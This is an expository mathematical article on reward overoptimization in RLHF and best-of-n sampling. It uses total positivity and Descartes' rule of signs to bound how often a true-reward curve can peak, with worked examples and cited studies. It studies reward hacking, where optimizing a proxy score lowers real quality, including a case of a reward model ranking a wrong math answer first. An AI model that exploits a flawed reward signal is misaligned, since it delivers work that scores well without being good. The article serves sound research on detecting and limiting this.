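# When overoptimization curves have one peak and when they can have several

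## Proxy reward, true reward and the curve between them

Developers of AI systems often want a quality that they cannot compute, such as helpfulness, so they optimize a score that stands in for it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and a separate reward model learns from their choices to score any response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes such reward models as proxies for the true objective. Strong enough optimization can raise the score while the quality falls, which researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking. An overoptimization curve plots real quality against optimization strength.

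In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured several such curves. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, answer each grade-school math problem in the GSM8K benchmark up to 512 times, and used the answer that a reward model scored highest as the reply. Accuracy rose with the number of answers to a peak of 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

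One wrong answer from their study helps explain the fall. In the problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. The response used tidy numbered steps but halved David's 100 pounds instead of Sarah's 400, so its answer was 50 pounds instead of 100. The reward model ranked it first of 1,000. A response like this may be rare in a few draws, but more draws make it more likely that one will appear and be ranked first.

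### Two ways to optimize against a proxy

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the proxy reward, a score one can compute, from the true reward, the quality one wants. For a math problem, the true reward can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. When no such check exists, a stronger "gold" reward model can stand in for the true reward, as in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The base policy, written π₀, is the model's distribution over responses to a prompt before any selection or training on the proxy.

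The GSM8K example uses best-of-n, which draws n independent responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The model's weights don't change, and n sets the strength of the optimization.

Exponential tilting reweights the base policy instead. A response y with proxy reward r(y) gets the new probability

π_β(y) = π₀(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z(β),

where Z(β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0 this is the base policy, and as β grows the probability moves toward the highest scores.

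The formula comes from a trade-off between a high proxy reward and closeness to the base policy. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose the goal is to maximize the average proxy reward minus (1/β) times this divergence. Substituting the definition of π_β turns the objective into (1/β) log Z(β) − (1/β) KL(π‖π_β). Only the last term depends on π, and it is best when π equals π_β. The tilted policy is therefore the exact optimum of the standard RLHF objective. Nobody can sample from it exactly for a large language model, because Z(β) sums over every possible response, and a real training run may end up somewhere else.

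### Proxy quantiles and the calibration curve

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score, or applying any other strictly increasing function, doesn't change which response wins. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the score with its proxy quantile u, the share of base-policy responses to the same prompt that score lower. A response at u = 0.9 outscores 90% of the base policy's responses to that prompt.

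When scores are continuous, the quantile u of a response drawn from the base policy is uniform between 0 and 1. All n draws fall below a given level u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's quantile has density n uⁿ⁻¹. At n = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of responses.

The same density gives the KL divergence of best-of-n. The winner's density is n uⁿ⁻¹ times that of the base policy, and the average of log u over winners is −1/n, so

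KL = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 0.64 nats at n = 4, 3.2 at n = 64 and 5.2 at n = 512. The value is exact for continuous scores. It is an upper bound for a real model, where a single response can have noticeable probability, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as one. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a finer estimate that accounts for the probability of the selected response.

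The calibration curve Q(u) is the average true reward of responses at proxy quantile u. Take twenty invented responses to one math question, all equally likely under the base policy, with four at each of five proxy scores:

| Proxy score | Responses | Correct | Proxy quantile u | Q(u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 1.9 | 4 | 4 | 0.6 | 1 |
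| 2.6 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

Each value of Q applies to the one-fifth of the base policy's responses that starts at the listed quantile. The proxy is informative over most of its range but wrong at the top, where three out of four responses are incorrect.

The true-reward curve V gives the expected true reward at each strength of optimization. For best-of-n, it is the average of Q with weight n uⁿ⁻¹. In this example, a single draw is correct with probability 0.45. With ties broken at random, best-of-2 gives 0.55, best-of-4 gives 0.51, best-of-8 gives 0.37 and best-of-16 gives 0.27. As n grows, the curve approaches 0.25, the value of Q in the top band, which is lower than the 0.45 from a single draw.

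The example also shows how loose the KL formula can be when scores tie. Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.48 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. The divergence cannot exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats, for any n, because selection can at most restrict the choice to the top fifth.

To simplify their analysis, Khalaf and colleagues assume that the proxy rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, which amounts to using u as the score. This doesn't change the result of best-of-n with continuous scores, which depends only on their order. But an exponentially tilted policy also depends on the actual scores, because exp(βu) and exp(βr) weight the responses differently.

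### Counting peaks

A curve is single-peaked if it never falls before some point and never rises after it. This includes curves that only rise or only fall, which have their peak at one end. A turning point is where a curve switches between rising and falling. In a list of values, the number of turning points is the number of times the differences between consecutive values change sign, ignoring zeros. A plateau is a stretch of the curve, or a limit it approaches, where more optimization barely changes true reward. A flat stretch between two rises adds no turning point.

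Replacing n with any strictly increasing function of n doesn't change the number or heights of the peaks, because it stretches or compresses the curve horizontally but keeps the values of V in the same order. For best-of-n with continuous scores, we can therefore use n, log n or the KL divergence as the horizontal axis. Under exponential tilting, we can use either β or the KL divergence, because the divergence grows with β at a rate of β times the variance of the proxy reward, and so increases as long as the scores vary.

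A curve is concave if each further step along the axis brings less gain or more loss than the one before, and relabelling the axis can remove this property. Suppose true reward is 0, 3, 4, 3, 0, −5 and −12 at n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The changes per doubling of n are +3, +1, −1, −3, −5 and −7, so the curve is concave against log n. The changes per added sample over the last three intervals are −0.375, −0.31 and −0.22, so the fall slows and the curve is not concave against n, though the peak is still at n = 4. Concavity on some axis is enough to guarantee a single peak on every relabelled axis, so a curve that is not concave on one particular axis may still have only one peak.

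Training steps need more care because KL divergence may not increase from one step to the next. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, it rose throughout, roughly with the square of the number of steps when they applied no KL penalty. But *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025) reports a run with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, in which the divergence fluctuated after the model's answers hit a length limit and then stayed stable. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the plotted divergence sometimes falls between successive checkpoints, though these values were exported and we only partly know how they were processed.

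If KL falls between checkpoints, the curve of true reward against steps can have turning points that the curve against KL lacks. For example, if true reward equals KL and four successive checkpoints have divergences of 1, 3, 2 and 4, true reward rises steadily against KL but rises, falls and rises again against steps. Two checkpoints can also have the same divergence but different true rewards, in which case true reward is not a function of KL.

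### The shapes an imperfect proxy allows

Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, perhaps by a lot, but the ranking is right. Best-of-n therefore returns the candidate with the highest true reward, and adding another candidate can never lower that reward. Under exponential tilting, the constant cancels, and the expected true reward rises with β at a rate equal to the true reward's variance. The size of the error is therefore a poor guide to the curve, which depends on whether the error changes which responses the optimization favors.

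Khalaf and colleagues list four possible shapes. The table adds the case of repeated turns.

| Shape of the true-reward curve | Turning points | Name used by Khalaf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | 0 | monotonic improvement |
| Rise, then fall | 1 | reward hacking |
| Fall, then rise | 1 | reward grokking |
| Steady loss | 0 | immediate decline |
| Several peaks | 2 or more | none |

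A curve that falls and then rises has only one turning point, but it is not single-peaked because that point is a minimum. Its best value is at one of its ends, and a search that stops at the first decline may miss it.

Gui and colleagues found both steady gain and steady loss, at least over the range they tested. With one Skywork reward model on competition math problems, best-of-n accuracy was highest at n = 256, the largest value tested. With the Starling-7B reward model on Python programming tasks, selection lowered accuracy from the start, and best-of-32 was 16.5 percentage points less accurate than a single draw.

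*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) sorts curves into the same four basic shapes by their behavior at the two ends. Going from n = 1 to n = 2 improves accuracy exactly when a correct response outscores an incorrect one more than half the time. The limit for large n depends on whether correct or incorrect responses dominate the highest scores. The classification is useful, but the ends do not determine the middle. A curve that rises at first and eventually approaches perfect accuracy could still dip in between, so the four labels describe typical behavior, not a proved shape.

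Evidence for several peaks is harder to find. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used best-of-n to choose a robot's movements, scoring the candidates in a simulator whose physics they had deliberately distorted. In one group of obstacle-avoidance tasks, the share of episodes completed safely dropped from 34% at n = 30 to 14% at n = 50, then partly recovered at n = 75. The recovery could be a second turn in the curve, but it could equally be noise, since each figure comes from 50 episodes and Khattar and colleagues highlighted this group because it showed a strong effect.

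The question is which conditions on the proxy and the optimization method guarantee that the true-reward curve has a single peak, and which allow it to turn again or level off. Khalaf and colleagues present a single extremum as inevitable for a broad class of methods, and their tuning algorithm relies on it to find the best setting. Anyone who raises n until quality drops and then stops similarly assumes that there is no higher peak at a larger n.

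A best-of-n curve that has risen steadily so far can still fall later. Gui and colleagues prove that measurements up to a finite n can never rule this out, because another calibration curve, different only at the extreme top, can match them as closely as one likes and still eventually return true reward to the base policy's average. Suppose a proxy ranks responses perfectly, except that one response in every thousand is worthless and gets the top score. Best-of-10 picks a worthless response about 1% of the time, which a test could easily miss. Best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time, and best-of-5,000 more than 99% of the time.

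## Total positivity: why some averages cannot add sign changes

The true-reward curve is an average of the responses' true rewards, with weights that depend on the strength of optimization. Exponential tilting and best-of-n change only these weights. Theorems from a branch of mathematics called total positivity limit how often such an average can change direction.

In general form, the average is

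f(θ) = ∫ K(θ, x) g(x) dx,

where g is a fixed function and the kernel K(θ, x) is the weight on x at setting θ. For exponential tilting, θ is β, x is the proxy reward, and g(x) is the average true reward of responses with that proxy reward. When x takes only separate values, a sum replaces the integral.

### Sign changes and determinants

The number of sign changes in a list of numbers is how often the sign switches, ignoring zeros. The list 2, 0, −1, −3, 4 has two sign changes. The number of sign changes of a function g is the largest count in any list g(x₁), …, g(x_m) with x₁ < … < x_m. On the real line, x² − 1 has two sign changes, and x² has none, although it touches zero.

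Total positivity is a condition on determinants. Choose settings θ₁ < … < θ_m and points x₁ < … < x_m, and put K(θᵢ, xⱼ) in row i and column j of a matrix. The kernel is totally positive of order r if every such matrix, of every size up to r, has a non-negative determinant. Order 1 therefore means only that K is never negative. Order 2 adds the condition

K(θ₁, x₁) K(θ₂, x₂) − K(θ₁, x₂) K(θ₂, x₁) ≥ 0,

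and order 3 adds the same requirement for 3×3 determinants. Terminology varies: Belton, Guillot and colleagues (2021), in *Preservers of totally positive kernels and Pólya frequency functions*, call such kernels totally non-negative and keep "totally positive" for strictly positive determinants.

The standard example is exp(θx). With well-chosen settings, its values are whole numbers:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
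|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| θ = log 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| θ = log 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The top-left 2×2 determinant is 1·2 − 1·1 = 1. The full determinant is 1·(32 − 16) − 1·(16 − 4) + 1·(4 − 2) = 6. Both are positive, but one table doesn't prove positivity for every choice of points. The proof below uses Descartes' rule of signs.

Multiplying a kernel by a positive function of θ alone, or of x alone, does not change its order of total positivity, because it only multiplies each determinant by positive numbers. Relabelling θ or x with an increasing function also keeps the order. The exponentially tilted policy is exp(βr) times π₀ and 1/Z(β), so it has the same order as exp(βr). The best-of-n density n uⁿ⁻¹ is exp(n log u) times n and 1/u, so it has the same order as an exponential kernel too.

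### Order 2 and likelihood ratios

For a positive kernel, dividing turns the order-2 condition into an equivalent one, that the ratio K(θ₂, x)/K(θ₁, x) never falls as x grows. *Total Positivity Properties of American Options* (Glasserman, Li and Pirjol, 2026) uses this form to interpret option prices. When K(θ, x) is a probability density in x, the condition is the likelihood-ratio order, which means that raising the setting from θ₁ to θ₂ multiplies the density at larger x by a larger factor.

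Bogso (2014), in *An application of multivariate total positivity to peacocks*, gives Karlin's criterion that a smooth positive kernel K(θ, x) is totally positive of order 2 exactly when ∂² log K/∂θ∂x is never negative. A Gaussian density with variance t, centered at θ, meets the criterion because this derivative is always 1/t. The Cauchy kernel 1/(1 + (x − θ)²), which has much heavier tails, is not totally positive of order 2, since its determinant at θ = 0 and 1 and x = 3 and 4 is 1/10 · 1/10 − 1/17 · 1/5, or about −0.002. More generally, a positive density that only shifts with θ has order 2 exactly when its logarithm is concave.

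The likelihood-ratio order implies the more familiar first-order stochastic dominance, which means that for every threshold t, the probability that x exceeds t is at least as high at θ₂ as at θ₁. Both densities integrate to 1, so unless they are equal, their rising ratio must start below 1 and end above it. The difference K(θ₂, x) − K(θ₁, x) therefore goes from negative to positive at some point c. If t is at or above c, the density at θ₂ is higher everywhere above t, so x is more likely to exceed t. If t is below c, the density at θ₂ is lower everywhere below t, so x is less likely to fall below t and more likely to exceed it.

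The converse fails. Consider two distributions over three points:

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower setting | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Higher setting | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Ratio | 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.5 |

The probability of reaching at least 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and that of reaching 3 rises from 0.2 to 0.3, so the higher setting dominates. But the ratio drops at the last point. Dominance is enough to raise the average of any increasing function, but it doesn't ensure that an average changes sign in the same order as the function. If g is 0, −1 and 1.6 at the three points, its only sign change is from negative to positive, but its average goes from +0.02 at the lower setting to −0.02 at the higher one.

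A rising likelihood ratio rules this out, and Orrillo (2026), in *Strictly Speaking*, gives a short argument. Suppose g is negative below c and positive above it, and write R(x) for the ratio K(θ₂, x)/K(θ₁, x). Above c, g is positive and R(x) is at least R(c). Below c, g is negative and R(x) is at most R(c). Either way g(x)R(x) ≥ g(x)R(c), and averaging both sides with the weights K(θ₁, x) gives

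f(θ₂) ≥ R(c) f(θ₁).

Once f is non-negative, it can't become negative at a higher setting. Orrillo also proves a converse for continuous positive kernels. If some likelihood ratio is not strictly increasing, then some g with one sign change gives an f that is non-negative at one setting and zero or negative at a higher one.

### Karlin's theorem

Samuel Karlin extended this from one sign change to any number. If K is totally positive of order r and g has k ≤ r − 1 sign changes, then f has at most k sign changes. If f has exactly k, its signs come in the same order as those of g. Controlling k sign changes therefore requires order k + 1, so one change requires order 2 and two require order 3. *Unimodality preservation by ratios of functional series and integral transforms* (Karp, Vishnyakova and Zhang, 2024) states the integral version for continuous g, provided the integral converges uniformly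 on every closed and bounded range of θ.

The theorem applies to Gaussian smoothing, which averages a function under a normal distribution with mean η and variance 1. The Gaussian kernel is totally positive of every order, so the average has no more sign changes in η than the original function. *The EM Algorithm is Adaptively-Optimal for Unbalanced Symmetric Gaussian Mixtures* uses this result in a 2021 proof about fitting mixtures.

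The role of the determinants is easiest to see with two sign changes. The argument below adapts one for matrices from *Characterizing total positivity* (Choudhury, 2021) and assumes that the determinants of K are strictly positive.

Let g be negative, then positive, then negative. Write b₁(θ), b₂(θ) and b₃(θ) for the integrals of K(θ, x)|g(x)| over the three stretches, so that f = −b₁ + b₂ − b₃. If f had three sign changes, its signs would alternate at some four settings θ₁ < θ₂ < θ₃ < θ₄. Make a 4×4 matrix with one row per setting and the columns f, b₁, b₂ and b₃. Its determinant is zero, because the first column is a combination of the other three. Expanding down that column gives

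f(θ₁)D₁ − f(θ₂)D₂ + f(θ₃)D₃ − f(θ₄)D₄ = 0,

where each D is the 3×3 determinant of b₁, b₂ and b₃ at the three settings left over. Each D adds up 3×3 determinants of K with positive weights, so it is positive. But the signs of f alternate, so all four terms have the same sign and cannot add up to zero. Hence f has at most two sign changes.

*Internally Hankel k-positive systems* (2021) states that a matrix is totally positive of order k if and only if it never increases a count of up to k − 1 sign changes and keeps their order whenever the count stays the same. No weaker condition on the determinants can therefore give the same guarantee for every g.

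The theorem also requires g to be the same function at every θ. If g could vary with θ, it could equal sin θ for all x. At each θ, this g is constant in x and so has no sign changes. Yet its average under any probability density is sin θ, which changes sign infinitely often as θ varies. Even a totally positive kernel therefore doesn't limit the sign changes of the average if the relation between x and true reward shifts as optimization proceeds.

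### Descartes' rule and the exponential kernel

For the exponential kernel, calculus gives a proof without determinants. Take a sum

F(θ) = a₁ exp(θx₁) + … + a_m exp(θx_m), with x₁ < … < x_m,

whose coefficients are not zero. Descartes' rule of signs bounds the number of zeros of F by the number of sign changes in a₁, …, a_m. The usual statement concerns the positive roots of a polynomial, and substituting exp(θ) for its variable gives this one. Albouy and Fu (2013), in *Some remarks about Descartes' rule of signs*, present the classical proof, which removes one sign change at a time.

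If the coefficients have no sign changes, every term has the same sign and F is never zero. Otherwise, suppose the sign changes between aᵢ and aᵢ₊₁, and let c be a number between xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁. Multiplying F by exp(−cθ), which is never zero, leaves its zeros unchanged. Differentiating the product then turns each coefficient aⱼ into aⱼ(xⱼ − c). This flips the signs of only the coefficients with xⱼ < c, so it removes the sign change between aᵢ and aᵢ₊₁ and keeps all the others.

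Rolle's theorem completes the step. The derivative of a smooth function has a zero between any two zeros of the function, so if the derivative has at most k − 1 zeros, F has at most k. Repeating the step reduces the number of sign changes to zero. Anari (2026), in *Gårding's Theorem for Posynomials*, uses a similar induction to prove that the bound holds even when a zero of multiplicity two counts twice.

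Because F must pass through zero to change sign, it has no more sign changes than its coefficients. The x₁ term dominates for very negative θ, and the x_m term dominates for very large θ. F therefore has the sign of a₁ at the left end and the sign of a_m at the right end. If F has as many sign changes as its coefficients, its signs also occur in the same order as theirs. *Contrastive Moments* (2023) extends the rule from sums to integrals, again using Rolle's theorem and induction on the number of sign changes.

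Here is a case with three terms. A base policy gives three equally likely responses with proxy rewards 0, 1 and 2 and true rewards 0, 7 and 2. For which β does the tilted policy have an expected true reward above 3? Subtracting 3 from each true reward leaves −3, 4 and −1, so V(β) − 3 has the same sign as

F(β) = −3 + 4 exp(β) − exp(2β).

The coefficients have two sign changes. To remove the one between −3 and 4, multiply by exp(−β/2) and differentiate, which gives

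1.5 exp(−β/2) + 2 exp(β/2) − 1.5 exp(3β/2).

Only one sign change remains, and multiplying by exp(−β) and differentiating again removes it, leaving the coefficients −2.25, −1 and −0.75. The first derivative therefore has at most one zero, and F has at most two. Solving the quadratic in exp(β) gives both zeros of F, β = 0 and β = log 3 (about 1.10), and F is positive between them.

The rule gives an upper limit, and the true count can be lower. At level 3.5 instead of 3, the coefficients are −3.5, 3.5 and −1.5. They have the same signs as before, but the quadratic has no real roots, so V never reaches 3.5. It peaks at about 3.16, near β = 0.5, then declines toward 2. The signs alone cannot give a tighter limit than Descartes' rule. Albouy and Fu prove that, for any exponents and any pattern with k sign changes, suitable coefficients produce k zeros at any chosen places. The same is true of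 k − 2 zeros, k − 4 and so on.

Descartes' rule also shows that every 3×3 determinant of exp(θx) with ordered points is positive, which the table of exponentials left open. If one were zero, some combination of three exponentials, with coefficients not all zero, would vanish at three different settings. But three coefficients have at most two sign changes, so the rule allows at most two zeros. We can slide any ordered choice of points into any other without making two of them meet, and the determinant is never zero along the way, so it has the same sign everywhere. That sign is positive because the determinant in the table is 6. The same argument works at every size, so exp(θx) is totally positive of every order.

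### Increasing and single-peaked functions

Sign changes bear on the shape of a curve through its horizontal levels. Suppose the kernel integrates to 1 at every setting. Then averaging a constant returns the same constant, and for every level λ,

f(θ) − λ = ∫ K(θ, x) (g(x) − λ) dx.

The crossings of f with level λ are sign changes of the left side, and Karlin's theorem compares them with the crossings of g.

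Under total positivity of order 2, the average f of an increasing function g is also increasing. For any level λ, g − λ changes sign at most once, from negative to positive, so by the theorem the same is true of f − λ. If f fell anywhere, f − λ would change from positive to negative for any λ between the higher and lower values, contradicting the theorem.

With order 3, the average f of a single-peaked function g is also single-peaked. The function g crosses any level λ at most twice, and when it crosses twice, the signs of g − λ are negative, positive, negative. If f were not single-peaked, it would have a dip, meaning three settings θ₁ < θ₂ < θ₃ with f(θ₂) below both f(θ₁) and f(θ₃). For λ just above f(θ₂), the signs of f − λ at these settings would be positive, negative, positive. Two sign changes are the most f − λ can have, and they would have to come in the same order as those of g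 − λ, so f cannot have a dip.

This proof needs the rule about the order of signs, because two crossings alone could mean a valley as well as a peak. Choi and Smith (2017), in *Ordinal aggregation results via Karlin's variation diminishing property*, likewise pair order 2 with functions that cross zero once and order 3 with quasi-concave functions, the economists' term for single-peaked ones.

The peak may lie outside the range of settings. In the example with three responses, if the base policy were the tilted policy at β = 1, it would already be past the peak, and further tilting would only lower true reward. This is consistent with the theorem, because a curve that only falls also counts as single-peaked.

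The kernel must be normalized. Multiplying a kernel that integrates to 1 by a positive function a(θ) preserves its order, but the average of the constant function 1 becomes a(θ), which can have any number of peaks. Karp and colleagues handle kernels that do not integrate to 1 by taking a ratio of two integrals with the same kernel. If the kernel has order 3 and the ratio of the two integrands turns at most once, so does the ratio of the integrals. Exponential tilting has this form, with Z(β) as the denominator. Their definition of "unimodal" includes curves with a single valley as well as those with a single peak, but if the kernel is totally positive, any turn in the ratio of the integrals is of the same type as the turn in the ratio of the integrands.

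### Chaining kernels

Weights sometimes arise in two steps, for instance when selection acts on a score and the score is itself a quality plus a random error. Let L(u, x) be the kernel of one step and K(x, y) that of the other. The combined kernel is

M(u, y) = ∫ L(u, x) K(x, y) dx.

If L and K are both totally positive of order r, so is M, provided the integral converges absolutely. If their orders differ, M is totally positive of the smaller order.

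For order 2, Bogso writes out the identity behind the rule. Each 2×2 determinant of M is an integral, over all pairs x₁ < x₂, of a determinant of L times the matching determinant of K. Every product is non-negative, so the integral is too. For example, the first two rows of the exponential table are (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 4). Multiplying the matrix they form by the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged gives a 2×2 matrix with rows (3, 7) and (7, 21) and determinant 63 − 49 = 14. The three pairs of columns in the original two rows have determinants 1, 3 and 2, and 1² + 3² + 2² is also 14.

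Adding kernels does not in general preserve total positivity of order 2, as Glasserman and colleagues note. Similarly, a sum of functions that each cross zero once can cross zero several times.

### From Descartes to Karlin

René Descartes stated his rule of signs in 1637 without a proof. According to *Historical account and ultra-simple proofs of Descartes' rule of signs* (Bensimhoun, 2013), most historians credit the first rigorous proof to Jean-Paul de Gua in the 1740s. De Gua's second proof already used the trick of multiplying by a power and differentiating. Edmond Laguerre, apparently unaware of this work, rediscovered the trick in 1883 and extended the rule to real exponents, the form needed for exponential sums.

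Laguerre also found that if one multiplies a polynomial in x by exp(sx) and expands the product as a power series, the number of sign changes among the coefficients never increases as s grows. Michael Fekete proved this in correspondence with George Pólya in 1912, and Pólya called the property "variation diminishing". In 1930 Isaac Schoenberg showed that a matrix has this property if all its square submatrices have non-negative determinants.

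Feliks Gantmacher and Mark Krein began the first systematic study of these matrices later in the 1930s. They discovered that an n×n matrix has n distinct positive eigenvalues if the determinants of its square submatrices are all strictly positive (Fomin and Zelevinsky, *Total Positivity*). Their 1950 book tied total positivity more closely to the counting of sign changes. Karlin extended the theory to kernels and integrals from the 1950s on, and his 1968 monograph is still the standard reference. Pinkus (2010, *Afterword*) names Schoenberg, Krein, Gantmacher and Karlin as the four main figures in this history.

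Economists and computer scientists still use the theorem for problems about rankings. In *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity*, Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2026) used it to study how a contest should divide a fixed budget among ranked contestants. They found that, for a wide class of goals, the best scheme pays nothing for last place and the same amount for every place between first and last.

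## Best-of-n: the curve turns no more often than the calibration curve

In best-of-n, the true-reward curve V is the average of the calibration curve Q with weight n uⁿ⁻¹. This weight has the same total positivity as an exponential kernel, so Karlin's theorem limits how often V can turn. Gui and colleagues derive that V never has more turning points than Q. It can have fewer, because best-of-n smooths Q and can erase bends close together.

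### The value of one more sample

Written as an integral, the average of Q is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

This assumes continuous scores. If scores tie and we break ties at random, the formula still holds with Q constant across each tied band.

Now suppose we have drawn n responses and draw one more. The newcomer changes the result only if it outranks the current winner. In that case, the expected true reward changes by the net movement of Q between the two quantiles. The movement of Q at a particular level u therefore counts only if the old winner lies below u and the newcomer lies above it. The old winner lies below u with probability uⁿ, and the newcomer lies above u with probability 1 − u. Multiplying the two and adding up over all levels gives

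V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u),

where dQ(u) stands for the change in Q at u. If Q is a step function, the integral is a sum over its jumps. In general, Q must have bounded variation, which means that all its rises and falls add up to a finite total.

The earlier example with twenty responses has four jumps:

| Level u | Jump in Q | Effect on V of the second sample | Effect on V of the third sample |
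|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.25 | +0.040 | +0.008 |
| 0.4 | +0.50 | +0.120 | +0.048 |
| 0.6 | +0.25 | +0.060 | +0.036 |
| 0.8 | −0.75 | −0.120 | −0.096 |
| Total | | +0.100 | −0.004 |

Adding a second sample raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.45 to 0.55, and adding a third lowers it to 0.546. Every jump has a smaller effect when the third sample is added than when the second is, but the effect of the harmful jump at 0.8 shrinks the least.

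The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1). After 9 samples, the effect of the next one depends mostly on how Q changes near the 90th percentile, and after 99 samples, on how it changes near the 99th. The total weight is only 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), so gains shrink quickly even if Q rises steadily. If Q(u) = u, then V(n) = n/(n + 1), and the 100th sample adds about 0.0001.

### The shape-transfer theorem

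The theorem of Gui and colleagues applies when the scores are continuous and Q has bounded variation. The sequence V(2) − V(1), V(3) − V(2), … then has at most as many sign changes as Q has turning points. If the two counts are equal, V rises and falls in the same order as Q. An increasing Q therefore gives an increasing V, and a single-peaked Q gives a single-peaked V.

The quickest proof is to write the weight uⁿ(1 − u) as (1 − u) exp(n log u). This kernel is totally positive of every order, so Karlin's theorem gives both the limit and the order of the signs. Gui and colleagues also give a direct proof, which adapts the argument for Descartes' rule.

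Define D(x) = ∫ uˣ(1 − u) dQ(u) for every real x > 0, so that D(n) is the value of one more sample after n. D is continuous, so it has a zero wherever the sequence D(1), D(2), … changes sign. Let c be the level of Q's last turning point. Multiplying D by c⁻ˣ and differentiating removes the turn at c and at most one zero. Repeating this for each turning point shows that, unless Q is constant, D has no more zeros than Q has turning points.

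The theorem limits how many times V changes direction, which is a stronger result than limiting how often V crosses each horizontal level. For example, if Q climbs in a zigzag whose dips never overlap in height, it crosses each level at most three times, however many dips it has. Applying Karlin's theorem to Q minus a constant would then show only that V crosses each level at most three times, which doesn't limit the number of dips in V.

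V can have fewer turning points than Q because a peak in its formula can fall below n = 1. For example, let Q be 1 between the 10th and 30th percentiles and 0 elsewhere. Then V(n) = 0.3ⁿ − 0.1ⁿ, which is 0.20 for a single draw and 0.08 for best-of-2. The formula peaks at n = 0.59, but n must be at least 1, so the actual curve only falls.

### When to stop sampling

The single-peaked case has a shorter proof. Suppose Q never falls before level c and never rises after it. Dividing the value of one more sample by cⁿ gives

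(V(n+1) − V(n))/cⁿ = ∫_{u≤c} (u/c)ⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u) − ∫_{u>c} (u/c)ⁿ(1 − u) |dQ(u)|.

The integral over u ≤ c adds up the gains from the rising part of Q, and it cannot grow with n because u/c is at most 1 there. The integral over u > c adds up the losses from the falling part, and it cannot shrink as n grows because u/c is above 1 there. So once the losses match or exceed the gains, they do so for every larger n.

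So if Q is single-peaked, we can increase n one sample at a time and stop at the first sample that does not raise V, because no larger n can do better. In the example with twenty responses, the third sample is the first that does not raise V, so best-of-2 is optimal.

If Q falls anywhere after c, the losses eventually exceed the gains, so the best n is finite. Gui and colleagues state this for a Q that strictly decreases all the way to the top, but any drop after c is enough. In the example, Q is flat across its top fifth, so it fails their condition, yet the best n is still 2.

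"Does not help" refers to the average over many runs, because we can't tell from a single run whether another sample would improve the result in general. The rule requires true rewards for a representative set of responses, and the resulting estimates of V are noisy. This noise matters most where V climbs slowly. With Q(u) = u, for example, the rule should never stop, but an error of 0.0001 in the estimated gain could stop it at the 100th sample.

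A more serious problem is that Q may not be single-peaked, in which case the first sample that doesn't help may only mark a local peak.

### Two peaks that survive and two that merge

Let Q be 1 for u between 0.90 and 0.99 and between 0.999 and 0.9999, and 0 elsewhere. The proxy then ranks correct responses between its top 10% and top 1%, incorrect ones between its top 1% and top 0.1%, correct ones again down to the top 0.01%, and incorrect ones above that. Integrating over the two windows gives

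V(n) = 0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ + 0.9999ⁿ − 0.999ⁿ.

Now move the windows closer together, to 0.90–0.95 and 0.97–0.99, so that

V(n) = 0.95ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ − 0.97ⁿ.

| n | V with windows 0.90–0.99 and 0.999–0.9999 | V with windows 0.90–0.95 and 0.97–0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 26 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 270 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| 2,560 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
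| 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

When the windows are far apart, V peaks at n = 26, falls until n = 270, and peaks again near n = 2,560. When they are close together, V peaks only once, at n = 24. In both cases Q has three turning points, two peaks and the valley between them, so the theorem allows V to have up to three.

The value of one more sample shows where the limit of three comes from. With the windows far apart, it is

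V(n+1) − V(n) = 0.1 · 0.9ⁿ − 0.01 · 0.99ⁿ + 0.001 · 0.999ⁿ − 0.0001 · 0.9999ⁿ.

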